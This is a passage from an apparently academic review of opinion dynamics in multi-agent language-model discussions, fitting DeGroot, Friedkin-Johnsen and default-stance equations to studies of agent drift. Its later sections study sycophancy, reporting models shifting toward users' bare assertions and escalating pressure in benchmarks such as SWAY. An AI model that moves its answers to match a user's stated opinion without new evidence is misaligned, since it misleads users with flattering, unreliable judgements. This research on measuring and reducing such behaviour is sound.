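A later study only partly supports the asymmetry. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) put 100 agents on networks and varied how often like-minded agents were connected. Every agent started at one of the two extremes and discussed the statement that the ship is the same. Llama 3.2 populations drifted toward agreeing with the statement when the two camps were well connected, even if only 10% of agents agreed with it at the start. In individual encounters between the camps, however, agents moved up the opinion scale about as readily as down. That comparison grouped the seven opinions into a lower and an upper half, which may have hidden a difference within each half.

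Most opinion changes in Llama populations came from encounters between agents in different camps, whereas under a narrow confidence bound only agents with similar opinions would influence each other. This is partly due to the procedure, because two agents who met with identical opinions couldn't change them.

Gemma 3 populations hardly moved in 100 rounds. The agents may have been completely stubborn, or their confidence bound may have been narrower than the distance between the extremes, with no moderates to connect them. But on networks with enough contact between the camps, Gemma agents did move once the prompt told them their neighbours' opinions. The starting distances were the same as before, so a fixed bound can't explain the change.

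### What would settle the question

In an ordinary discussion, peers with more distant opinions also make different arguments. If a model responds less to a firm opponent of vaccination than to a mild sceptic, the reason may be that the firm opponent's opinion is further from the model's own or that the argument is worse. Argument quality does seem to matter. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kaur in which sycophancy rose with the strength of the user's argument.

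A decisive test would use the same argument throughout and change only its author's stated position. For instance, the argument that many electric car buyers would have bought one without a subsidy could be attributed to a firm opponent of subsidies, a mild sceptic or a supporter making a concession. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses a similar design to test the effect of authority, comparing a user's opinion alone with the same kind of opinion accompanied by a stated level of expertise.

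A test of bounded confidence has to vary the model's own starting stance as well as the author's. Otherwise the most distant authors are always on the other side of the issue, and the test can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of position. Dhayalkar's grid of 49 combinations varied both, but its messages contained estimates instead of arguments.

Such a test would measure what Brockers and colleagues call the influence-response function, which gives a model's change of opinion in one round for each opinion it might hear. If D is the author's stance minus the model's, the rules predict different curves:

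| Rule | Change in the model's stance |
|---|---|
| DeGroot | p·D, growing steadily with distance |
| Hard bound | p·D up to a distance of ε, then zero |
| Exponential decay | p·D·exp(-γ\|D\|), largest at a distance of 1/γ and smaller beyond it |
| Directional acceptance | larger for an author above the model than for one equally far below |

With only one author, the exponential rule must leave out the division by the sum of the weights, or γ would have no effect.

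The test also needs a control like Dhayalkar's, in which the model reconsiders without hearing from anyone. Subtracting the drift in that control leaves the change that depends on the author. Repeating the test with the statement negated would show whether any remaining asymmetry favours one side of the issue or whichever side agrees with the wording.

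## The model's own default stance

In the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence models, participants are influenced only by opinions that someone in the group holds now or held at the start. Some groups of language models change their opinions in ways that this influence explains poorly or not at all. Yang's Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points below their starting average on whether the Earth is flat. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Sol groups that started entirely on one side of a policy question ended up split.

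### A pull from outside the group

The common equation allows for such movements through its last term, d·b. For participant i,

x_i(t+1) = a·x_i(t) + p·x̄_i(t) + s·x_i(0) + d·b

The default stance b is a fixed number that need not match anyone's opinion in the conversation. In the simplest version, all copies of a language model have the same b on a given topic.

Stubbornness and the default weight have opposite effects on disagreement. The term s·x_i(0) pulls each agent back to its own starting point, which keeps agents apart, while d·b pulls all of them to the same point. If p and s are both zero, the gap between two agents shrinks to a times its previous size in every round, so agents can converge without influencing each other.

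The equation also gives the group's final average. Suppose everyone hears everyone else equally and has the same weights, and let m(t) be the group's average stance. Averaging the equation over all participants gives

m(t+1) = (a + p)·m(t) + s·m(0) + d·b

and the average stops moving at

m* = (s·m(0) + d·b) / (s + d)

The weights a and p affect how quickly the group gets there but not where it ends up. If s is zero, even a tiny d eventually takes the whole group to b.

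### Leaving the starting range

Under the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules, every stance stays within the range from m, the lowest initial stance in the group, to M, the highest.

1. If every stance in round t is between m and M, so is every stance in round t+1, because each one is a weighted average of stances from round t and, in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a first stance.
2. Every stance in round 0 is between m and M, so every later stance is too.

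The same argument applies to bounded confidence, which also averages current stances. The argument fails when d is above zero and b is below m or above M, because the average then includes a number outside the starting range. Stances can then move beyond that range, as far as b.

Under the classical rules, a group that starts in complete agreement never moves, because any average of identical numbers is that same number. With a default stance, the group can even change sides although no agent argued for the other side. For example, if every agent starts at -0.5, with a = 0.5, p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the group moves to -0.28 in the first round, -0.10 in the second and 0.04 in the third.

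If agents' opinions move outside their starting range, that rules out pure averaging, but it doesn't prove a default stance exists. Scoring errors can push a measured stance slightly past the edge. Agents may also treat each other's opinions as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three doctors start at 50% on a diagnosis, and independent evidence brings each of them to 60%. Each doctor's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they should reach odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, which is above all three individual estimates even though no default stance is involved.

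### Thirty agents and eight equations

Probine and colleagues tested how much the extra term improves predictions. Their groups of 30 agents ran on small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 and discussed climate change, gun control or vaccines. For each pair of language model and topic, they fitted the equations to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. The discussions lasted about ten time steps and started from various mixtures of opinion, including uniform, polarised and skewed ones.

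They compared eight versions of the weighted sum. Four had no default stance: DeGroot's equation, the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, and each of these with the distance weighting γ. The other four included a default stance, and two of those left out the peers. For three of the versions, the table gives the error in predicting a group's average stance, added up over a discussion. The last two columns give the default weight and default stance from the fullest version.

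| Language model | Topic | Error, Friedkin-Johnsen | Error, with default stance added | Error, default stance but no peers | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Climate change | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 | Gun control | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 | Vaccines | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | Climate change | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
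| Llama 3.1 | Gun control | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | Vaccines | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | Climate change | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 | Gun control | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 | Vaccines | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Including the default stance reduced the error by 81 to 88% for Llama and 56 to 66% for Qwen. In another test, with 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines, it reduced the error by 88%. Including the pull back to the first stance made almost no difference, and the Friedkin-Johnsen equation was hardly more accurate than DeGroot's.

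With weights like these, a group's starting point has little effect on where it ends up. If every agent in a Llama group heard all the others equally, the formula for m* predicts that a gun control discussion starting at an average of -0.5 would settle at 0.69, and one starting at 0.5 would settle at 0.81.

Gemma's discussions of climate change are the exception. The classical equations were already fairly accurate there, and adding the default stance reduced the error in the predicted average opinion only slightly. It also made predictions of the whole set of opinions worse, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted opinions would have to move to match the observed ones. Summed over a discussion, this distance rose from 1.03 to 1.16.

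The default stance also did not help predict how much the agents would disagree. The error in the predicted variance of opinions rose in all nine cases, by 6 to 21%. One possible reason is that using a single b for all 30 agents predicts more agreement than there was.

The equation does about as well without peers as with them, but this doesn't show that the agents ignored each other. The error in the average is a poor test of peer influence, because peers have no effect on the average in a group where everyone hears everyone equally, and probably have little effect on it in random networks like these. The Wasserstein distance is a better test, and on it the two versions were within 2% of each other. However, averaging with peers and a pull toward b both bring opinions closer together, so including one can partly make up for leaving out the other. The fitted peer weights were above zero in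 every case, and for Qwen on vaccines the peer weight was not far below the default weight.

### What else the term may have absorbed

The procedure of Probine and colleagues gives some specific reasons for their warning against reading b as a trait of the language model.

Until an agent had posted, they scored the sentence in its prompt that assigned its opinion, such as "I am a social media user who is skeptical of the statement". After that, they scored its full posts. If the embedding places a sceptical post nearer to agreement than a one-line declaration of scepticism, an agent will seem to move toward agreement as soon as it posts.

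All nine values of b are also positive, so every group was pulled toward agreeing with the statement it discussed. Some of this pull could be a general tendency to agree with statements, which Brockers and colleagues treat as separate from a model's leaning on the topic. Repeating the discussions with each statement negated would help tell the two apart.

The prompts may also matter. Besides restating the assigned opinion, they encouraged the agent to find new reasons and examples instead of repeating earlier ones. An agent assigned a view with few good arguments might run out of them and start conceding points.

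### Agents with nobody to talk to

A model with a default stance should drift toward it even when nobody else is speaking. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) tested for this drift in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* by pairing every group discussion with a solo run. They gave 25 agents opinions spread evenly around neutral on abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country. Each agent read its own and its neighbours' previous messages in the group runs, but only its own in the solo runs. All the agents in a run used the same open model, one of three with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

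Over ten rounds, the variance in the solo agents' opinions fell by 44% on average. In the groups, it fell by between 70% and 86%, depending on the network. About half of the apparent convergence in a group could therefore have happened without discussion.

A default pull alone doesn't fit the timing of the solo drift. The variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315 between the first and second rounds, then stayed almost level. With s = 0, a constant d would have kept reducing it. In the common equation, weights of about s = 0.75, d = 0.25 and a ≈ 0 would produce one such drop and no further change. A high s is plausible because the system prompt reminded each agent of its initial belief in every round. A simpler possible explanation is that only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so they may have written more mildly once that instruction was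 gone. Fadel and colleagues did not check whether the solo agents were drifting toward the opinion the model gives when it has no assigned role.

The group runs are also a problem for the default-stance equation. For a fully connected group, it predicts the same final average as in the solo runs, because peers have no effect on the average. The solo averages ended a median of 0.29 from neutral, but in 21 of the 36 fully connected groups, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side. Across all three types of network, 21 of 108 groups ended with all 25 agents at the same extreme. Averaging would have left these groups near neutral, where their average started. A default stance at the extreme would have moved the solo agents there too, but they became more moderate. Discussion seems to have amplified a lean that was weak in isolation, which a weighted sum with constant weights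 cannot do.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran a similar control with larger models, in which agents answered the questionnaire on electric vehicle subsidies repeatedly without any discussion. The spread of opinions among Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14, about as far as with discussion. Yet the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which opinions can converge only when agents influence each other, fit their discussions best. It fit well but wrongly attributed the convergence to mutual influence, and only the control revealed the error.

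The strength of the drift also depends on the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents more committed personas, such as a climate scientist convinced that rapid subsidies are a moral necessity. Without discussion, every Opus 5 agent was still on its assigned side after 20 rounds, although many had become more moderate. With discussion, in which other agents argued against the persona, only 60% stayed on their assigned side. If Opus 5 has a default stance on these subsidies, that stance alone was not enough to make agents with firmly worded personas switch sides.

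The topic also matters. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a pull toward a common point best explained the subsidy discussions, but a pull toward the two extremes better explained discussions of a four-day working week.

### Three agents in a ring

The agents in these experiments all had assigned opinions, but those in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* chose their own first answers. The three agents in each group diagnosed a disease by giving probabilities for the five most likely out of 42. Each agent heard from one neighbour, so that influence could travel around a ring. Each of three language models discussed ten cases three times, for a total of 90 discussions.

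In one discussion of a COVID case, the three Llama agents began with nearly identical answers, at about 0.60 for COVID. By the end the probability had risen to 0.93. Averaging three numbers near 0.60 can't produce this, so the researchers added a pull toward a "hidden anchor", their name for a default stance:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + p·(x_j(t) - x_i(t)) + d_i·(b_i - x_i(t))

Here j is the neighbour that agent i hears, and each x is a list of 42 probabilities. The equation becomes DeGroot's if d_i = 0 and the Friedkin-Johnsen equation if b_i is the agent's own first answer. Unlike Probine and colleagues, the researchers let each agent have its own default stance, even though all three agents were copies of the same model.

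The table shows how well each equation, fitted to two discussions of a case, predicted the changes in the third. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is only as good as always predicting the average change, and a negative score is worse.

| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases in which the hidden anchor did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
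| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | -0.94 | 2 of 10 |

For Llama, the default stance carried over to new discussions of the same case. For Qwen, it helped slightly in most cases but made results worse in three, so the average did not improve.

The figure for gpt-oss overstates the failure because it comes mostly from the COVID case, where the score was -9.43. The average over the other nine cases is about 0, still below DeGroot's 0.14. Overfitting is the likely cause, since the researchers estimated the hidden-anchor equation's 130 free parameters for each case from 30 updates. Nearly all of those parameters are needed to describe three lists of 42 probabilities.

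The fitted default weights were about the same for all three language models, between 0.34 and 0.36 on average, but the location of the default stance differed. In Llama's default stance, the fitted probability of the correct disease was typically 0.33 outside the range of the agents' first answers, compared with 0.10 for the other two models. Because those two models' defaults were close to the agents' first answers, the equation nearly reduces to the Friedkin-Johnsen model for them. The discussions followed the same pattern, with an agent's probability for the correct disease leaving the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama's discussions, 23% of Qwen's and 27% of gpt-oss's. With a threshold of 0.02, all three models left the range in about three quarters of discussions, which may be mostly noise.

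This evidence suggests that some language models, but not all, have a default stance that differs from their first answer. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task and only one model with a clearly positive result. A single discussion also provides little information about any one agent, because the data determine the product d·b much better than b itself. An agent's default weight was not clearly different from zero in 46% of cases for Llama and 87% for gpt-oss.

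The design also had no control with a single agent. Llama's agents might have become more confident because the others agreed with them, as the three doctors would. The agents were copies of one model reading the same symptoms, so their agreement was not independent evidence, but they may have treated it as if it were.

### Why Noah looks different

Language models largely follow the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, which does not include a default stance, according to He and colleagues. Probine and colleagues' results seem to contradict that finding, but the two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

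Both studies found that stubbornness, the pull back to the first stance, is weak, even though both kept that stance in view. He and colleagues estimated susceptibilities of 0.82 to 0.98, which leave at most 0.18 for s, and Probine and colleagues found no value of s above 0.04.

The studies differ in what took up the remaining weight. From the averages that He and colleagues report, the peer weight in their groups of identical agents was roughly 0.60 to 0.75, compared with 0.004 to 0.17 in the groups of Probine and colleagues. The instructions probably account for some of this gap, because He and colleagues came close to telling their agents to average opinions, while Probine and colleagues told agents to justify their position.

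The topic probably explains some of this too. A language model's training data contains a great deal about vaccines and gun control but nothing about this particular Noah, so in his case the model has little default stance to return to. Yang's results also varied by topic within a single study. The groups that moved so far on the flat Earth hardly moved on remote work and nuclear power.

A default stance would have been hard to detect in the Noah discussions. Neither of the fitted equations had a term for one, so a shared leaning would have been counted as peer influence or error. The assigned opinions were also balanced between positive and negative, so the agents would have ended near the middle whether they averaged opinions equally or the models tended to be neutral about a stranger. Starting all five agents with a low opinion of Noah would separate the two explanations, because only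 a default stance could then raise the group's opinion of him.

Opinions on an invented topic can also drift for other reasons, such as errors in writing and reading comments, which moved groups toward roads in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

### What the default stance might be

The equation doesn't model where b comes from. Training is the likely source, and the best evidence is that when Brockers and colleagues trained Mixtral further, they could shift the opinion its discussions drifted to.

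It is harder to say which part of training matters. A model first learns to predict a huge body of text, and alignment training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Probine and colleagues suggest that alignment training gives models a consistent position on health misinformation, because accounting for the default stance tended to improve predictions most on vaccines. This evidence is indirect, and for Qwen the improvement was larger on gun control than on vaccines. Comparing the same model before and after alignment training would test this more directly.

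Some of a model's apparent opinion may be its writing style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, two copies of a model discussed a topic for 20 turns, and the researchers converted each message into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic. Different models' conversations ended in different regions of the vector space, even when they began from the same opening statement and both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". Each model's region was similar across topics, so the regions probably reflect style and habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, more than positions on particular issues. Probine and colleagues also scored stance from vectors, so a model's habitual style could have affected their estimates of b, although their embedding was trained to pick out stance.

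A default stance may also be knowledge. A group that moves away from the claim that the Earth is flat is moving toward the truth, and the ChatGPT agents of Chuang and colleagues dropped false beliefs in the same way. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, therefore divides a model's built-in preference into two parts. If n is the number of visible peers who chose an option in the last round, an agent chooses that option with a probability proportional to

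exp((λ·n + h_task + h_bias) / T)

where λ is the strength of conformity and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are. The term h_task is a preference for the correct answer, and h_bias is a preference that comes from training data or alignment and has nothing to do with correctness.

Only the sum of the two preferences affects an agent's choices, so separating them requires a question on which they favour different answers. In one of Okawa's experiments, six GPT-3.5 agents judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4, and Okawa compared their verdicts with people's. At low temperatures the agents quickly came to favour GPT-3.5's answers and agreed less with the human verdicts, so this default was a bias rather than knowledge. The diagnosis experiments also count against a general pull toward the truth. Llama had the clearest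 default stance of the three models, but its groups ended on the correct disease in only 43% of discussions, compared with 57% for each of the others.

Finally, b may be an opinion that the model doesn't have at the start but reaches by reasoning further. The model gives its first answer after little or no written reasoning. By the fourth round, the context contains several explanations, some of them the model's own, and the model may have worked out more of the problem. Many of the GPT-4o agents that Hao and colleagues tested changed their answers when merely asked to reconsider. In the equation, this looks the same as a pull toward an opinion that was there all along. But an opinion fixed by training should be the same in every discussion of a question, while one that comes from reasoning could depend on which arguments come up and could shift partway through. *Hidden Anchors* tried to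 check for such a shift by fitting the early and late rounds separately, but five updates per discussion were too few to give a stable answer.

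## Drift toward an interlocutor in a two-party conversation

In a group, many influences act on each agent at once. A conversation with a single user is simpler, especially if the user never changes position, like the simulated users of Nogueira and colleagues. The user's stance is then a constant, u, and the common equation becomes

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + p·u + s·x(0) + d·b

### Where the model settles

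At the resting point x*, another round changes nothing, so x* = a·x* + p·u + s·x(0) + d·b. Since 1 - a = p + s + d, this gives

x* = (p·u + s·x(0) + d·b) / (p + s + d)

The model's opinion settles at x*, a weighted average of the user's opinion, the model's first stance and its default stance, all of which are fixed. Each round multiplies the distance between the model's current opinion and x* by a factor a < 1.

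Suppose a model starts neutral, at x(0) = 0, and has a default stance of b = -0.5. It talks with a user who stays at u = 1, and the weights are a = 0.5, p = 0.2, s = 0.1 and d = 0.2. The resting point is (0.2 + 0 - 0.1)/0.5 = 0.2. The model moves to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and never gets more than a fifth of the way to the user, however long the conversation lasts.

If s and d are zero, the formula reduces to p·u/p = u, so the model ends in full agreement with the user for any positive p. The size of p affects only how long this takes. With p = 0.5 the model covers 90% of the distance in four rounds, and with p = 0.05 it needs 45.

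A sycophancy test that stops after one reply therefore measures something different from a test that lets the conversation run. In its first reply the model moves by

x(1) - x(0) = p·(u - x(0)) + d·(b - x(0))

Stubbornness has no effect on the first step, because the model is still at its first stance. The total movement in a long conversation is this first step divided by p + s + d, so it depends on how p compares with s and d.

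The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. For example, one neutral model might have a = 0.2, p = 0.4 and s = 0.4, and another a = 0.9 and p = 0.1. With a user at 1, the first model moves to 0.4 in the first round and never gets past 0.5. The second moves only to 0.1 in that round, but it overtakes the first model in the seventh round and approaches complete agreement with the user.

Running either test with users on opposite sides cancels the pull of the default stance. If the model has the same first stance with both users, its stances with users at 1 and -1 differ by 2p after one reply and eventually by 2p/(p + s + d). In the worked example, the stances are 0.1 and -0.3 after one reply and eventually 0.2 and -0.6.

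### Two copies of a model, twelve statements

Brockers and colleagues studied conversations between two copies of the same language model, in which neither side's stance was fixed. They used six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mixtral, DolphinMixtral, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In each discussion, the two copies exchanged three-sentence messages over five rounds about one of twelve statements. The statements covered questions with a scientific consensus, contested social issues, philosophy and personal taste. The researchers ran 25 discussions for each of the 25 combinations of starting opinions on each statement.

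Each agent's starting opinion came from a short monologue that a separate copy of the model wrote as a person with that view. The monologue stayed in the agent's system prompt throughout the conversation.

The researchers explained each change of opinion with four pulls. In the notation used here, on the scale from -1 to 1, agent i's stance changes after hearing agent j by

p·e^(-t/τ₁)·(x_j(t) - x_i(t)) + d·e^(-t/τ₂)·(b - x_i(t)) + q·e^(-t/τ₃)·(1 - x_i(t)) + r·e^(-t/τ₄)·(x_1(0) - x_i(t))

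plus random noise. The first term is the pull of the other speaker, which the researchers call interaction. The second is the pull toward the default stance, or topic bias. The third is the tendency to agree with any statement, and the fourth, called anchoring, pulls the second speaker toward the first speaker's opening stance. Both q and r can be negative, which makes them pushes. When the statement is negated, b changes sign but the agreement pull still points to 1, and that is how the fit tells the two apart.

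Each pull fades at its own rate. Its time constant τ is the number of rounds it takes to fall to about 37% of its initial strength.

The researchers fitted this equation separately to each language model with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, with their probabilities. The method is hierarchical because it estimates separate strengths for each topic but assumes that they come from a common distribution. When the data for one topic are noisy, data from the other eleven therefore help to estimate its strengths.

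The speakers' stances moved mostly in the first exchange or two, and only slightly after that. With every model except Grok, the two speakers ended closer together than they started. The two copies of Grok stayed roughly as far apart as they began.

For all six models, an equation with only the pull toward the default stance predicted the changes better than an equation with any other single term. The fitted defaults were strong on topics with a scientific consensus. On whether climate change is an important issue, they were between 0.92 and 1.00 for four of the models and 0.63 for DolphinMixtral, while Grok moved too little to reveal a default. On pizza and sushi, four models had defaults within 0.15 of neutral.

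These defaults did not always match the answers models gave when asked alone. Llama and GPT-4o mini both initially agreed that humans have free will, with scores of 0.43 and 0.50, but their fitted defaults were -1.00 and -0.85. Discussion apparently drew both models toward denying free will, so a model's prior opinion does not reliably predict where its conversations will end up.

Interaction ranked second for most models. In GPT-4o mini and Grok, the two more capable models, its standardized effect, which accounts for how much each term varied in the data, tended to exceed that of the default stance. But these two models also changed their opinions least, and their fitted interaction was weaker than Llama's, at 57% of its strength for GPT-4o mini and 17% for Grok. Their pull toward the default stance was weaker still, at about 21% and 7% of Llama's. Brockers and colleagues therefore attribute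 the larger share of interaction partly to small biases. They also note that these two models differ from the others in training and hosting as well as in capability.

The anchoring term was negative for every model except DolphinMixtral, so the second speaker tended to move slightly away from the first speaker's opening stance. This term alone predicted very little.

### Training a different default

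If the second term reflects opinions stored in a model's weights, changing the weights should change b. Brockers and colleagues tested this on Mixtral. They had GPT-4o mini rate about 30,000 Telegram messages on climate change using the five-point scale, and kept 725 messages for each point. They then trained five versions of Mixtral, one for each level of agreement, adjusting 0.25% of the parameters.

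For this test, the equation had a separate default for each starting opinion. In the ordinary models other than Mixtral, the default was unrelated to the opinion the prompt assigned. In ordinary Mixtral it rose a little with the assigned opinion, and in the trained versions it rose much more. Only the version trained on strong disagreement had a default on the side of disagreement. Prompting a model to disagree strongly did not produce such a default in any of the models the researchers compared.

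The test covers one model and one topic, but because it is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a good fit. Interaction also seemed somewhat stronger in the trained versions, though the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. The researchers suggest that once the model's default opinion is close to the assigned one, less of the movement comes from agents abandoning their assigned opinion.

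### Influence that fades

The common equation has constant weights, so the user's pull is as strong in the tenth round as in the first, but Brockers and colleagues found that the pulls weaken from round to round. The table converts their time constants into the share of each pull's initial strength that remains in the second round.

| Language model | Pull of the other speaker | Pull toward the default stance |
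|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | under 1% | 35% |
| Mixtral | 45% | 66% |
| DolphinMixtral | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72% | 7% |

In all the models except Grok, the influence of the other speaker fades faster than that of the default stance, so any remaining movement late in a discussion is mostly toward the default.

When influence fades, the model can stop moving well before it reaches the resting point. The weights must sum to 1, so the weight that p, s and d lose goes to a, and the model increasingly keeps its current stance. The table uses the earlier example of the neutral model talking with a user at 1 to compare constant pulls with pulls that fade with a time constant of one round.

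| Round | p = 0.2, s = 0.1, d = 0.2, constant | The same, fading | p = 0.2 only, constant | The same, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

With fading influence, a positive p no longer guarantees full agreement, even when nothing else affects the model's stance. The size of p now affects the final stance as well as how quickly the model moves toward it. Early arguments also matter more, because the stance has almost stopped changing by the time later ones arrive.

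Steps shrink as a model nears its resting point even under constant weights, so shrinking steps alone are not evidence of fading. Evidence of fading requires that the model stop while still some distance from everything that pulls on it, but stubbornness can also cause this. The equation of Brockers and colleagues has no term for the pull toward an agent's own first stance, although the monologue expressing that stance stayed in the system prompt throughout. Some of what they measured as fading may therefore be stubbornness.

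Having the user switch sides partway through could distinguish the two models. If the user in the table moved from 1 to -1 after round five, the model with constant weights, including constant stubbornness, would predict a fall from 0.19 to -0.20 in a single round. The model with faded weights would predict a value that stays at about 0.12. Neither speaker in these experiments was instructed to switch, and it is difficult to estimate p, s and d separately from ordinary transcripts.

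### Five turns of pressure

Influence showed less sign of fading in the conversations of Nogueira and colleagues, where the model kept one verdict throughout in only 31.5% of cases. When the simulated user took a side and asked for the model's opinion, the share of replies on the user's side rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the fifth. When the user argued without asking, it rose from 41% to 78%. Arguing would therefore appear nearly twice as effective as asking in a one-turn test, but the difference is small after five turns.

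Ranking types of conversation by drift can also give a different order from ranking them by final agreement. Models moved to the user's side during 51.0% of the conversations in which the user asked, but only 36.3% of those in which the user argued. The researchers explain that models often conceded to an arguing user in their first reply, which left little room to drift.

These percentages overstate the user's influence. If equal numbers of users took each side, a model that always stated its own view would agree with half of them, so 71% and 78% should be compared with 50%. Models also took sides when the user had no opinion. When an undecided user kept asking, 96% of replies took a side by the fourth turn. Part of the rise from 22% therefore came from models giving up neutrality, and some of them would have ended on the user's side anyway.

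Differences in pressure could explain why one study found a continuing rise and the other found rapid fading. In the study with the continuing rise, the simulated user was instructed to escalate from an open question in the first turn, through a demand to pick a side, to a final attempt at maximum pressure. A model whose peer weight was falling could keep moving if the user pushed harder each time. The models, topics and scoring also differed, so it is unclear from these two studies how common fading is.

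Single conversations in this benchmark are also noisy, so the averages are much more reliable than any one trajectory. When the researchers reran 148 conversations with identical settings, the final verdict matched in 79.1% of them.

A different approach stays with one turn but controls it tightly. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add one sentence to a question, such as "I'm certain OP is the asshole", and then repeat the question with the sentence negated. (OP is the person who posted a story on a Reddit forum and asked whether they were in the wrong.) Nothing else in the prompt changes. If P₊ is the share of questions on which the model gives a chosen answer when nudged toward it, and P₋ the share when nudged away from it, the score is

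log₁₀((P₊ + 0.000001) / (P₋ + 0.000001))

A model that gives the answer 80% of the time in one case and 40% in the other scores log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference.

This is close to comparing users at 1 and -1 after a single reply. The first stance and the default are the same in both versions, so they largely cancel and leave the effect of p. They don't cancel completely, because the score is a ratio. Shares of 2% and 1% also give 0.30, although the nudge changed far fewer answers.

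Six models had mostly positive scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. Average scores on the Reddit stories ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. On contested yes-or-no questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged -0.06 and moved away from users who claimed certainty.

The highest score, 5.97, came from Mistral Large 3 when it chose the better of two answers. This score is hard to compare with the others and can by itself dominate an average. The small constant that prevents division by zero also caps the score at 6, so 5.97 means that the model almost never chose the first answer when nudged away from it and chose it about 93% of the time when nudged toward it.

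The user's wording affected the models' answers, as did the side the user took. Expressions of certainty generally moved models more than "maybe" did, and commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the most consistent effect. p can therefore change with every message even if the user's opinion stays the same. Because the scores cover only one turn, they don't show how a model would respond to the tenth repetition of an opinion.

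### Sycophancy or learning

The peer weight p measures how far a model moves, but not why. A model that accepts a sound argument can have the same positive p as one that flatters, so p alone is not enough to judge a model's behavior.

Repetition offers one way to tell whether a model is giving a user's opinion too much weight. Suppose a model has no idea which of two answers is right, and a user who is right 60% of the time picks the first. The model should now be 60% confident in that answer. If the user repeats the opinion four more times without new reasons, the model should still be 60% confident. Treating each repetition as fresh evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and raise its confidence to 88%. A constant p makes this mistake because the user's unchanged stance moves the model again in every round. A sensible listener's p would fall toward zero once the user had nothing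 new to say, so fading influence can be a sign of good reasoning.

Another way is to remove the evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that because their added sentence contains no facts or arguments, a model that shifts is responding to social pressure. This slightly overstates the case, because even a bare opinion is some evidence. But a bare opinion is hard to accept as justification for the large effects. In the Reddit task, for example, the model has already read the whole story, and the user's certainty adds nothing to it.

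Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped some models but made Llama worse. It worked better to have models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 on contested questions when users sounded certain. A model that ignored users would also score zero, so they checked whether models still responded to evidence. Under the second procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when the prompt contained explicit evidence for or against a claim. So a model can, in principle, have a p near zero for bare assertions and a larger p for reasons.

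Nogueira and colleagues varied which model did the arguing. Against models that had taken a side, Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model, succeeded in 58.6% of conversations, compared with 71.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Against models that had been neutral, the rates were closer, at 77.3% and 83.6%. If Opus did better because its arguments were better, some of the movement is a response to reasons. But its advantage could also come from persistence, and Sabiazinho-4 still succeeded in most conversations.

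The researchers conclude that a stronger arguer matters mainly when there is an existing opinion to change. The common equation produces the same pattern even if the arguer's strength always matters. Suppose the weaker arguer has p = 0.2 and the stronger p = 0.3, with s = 0.2, d = 0 and a user at 1, and the judge records agreement above 0.3. A neutral model settles at 0.5 with the weaker arguer and 0.6 with the stronger, so the judge records agreement for both. A model that starts at -0.6 settles at 0.2 with the weaker arguer and 0.36 with the stronger, so the judge records agreement only for the stronger. The difference in strength doesn't show in the neutral model's verdicts because both stances are above the threshold.

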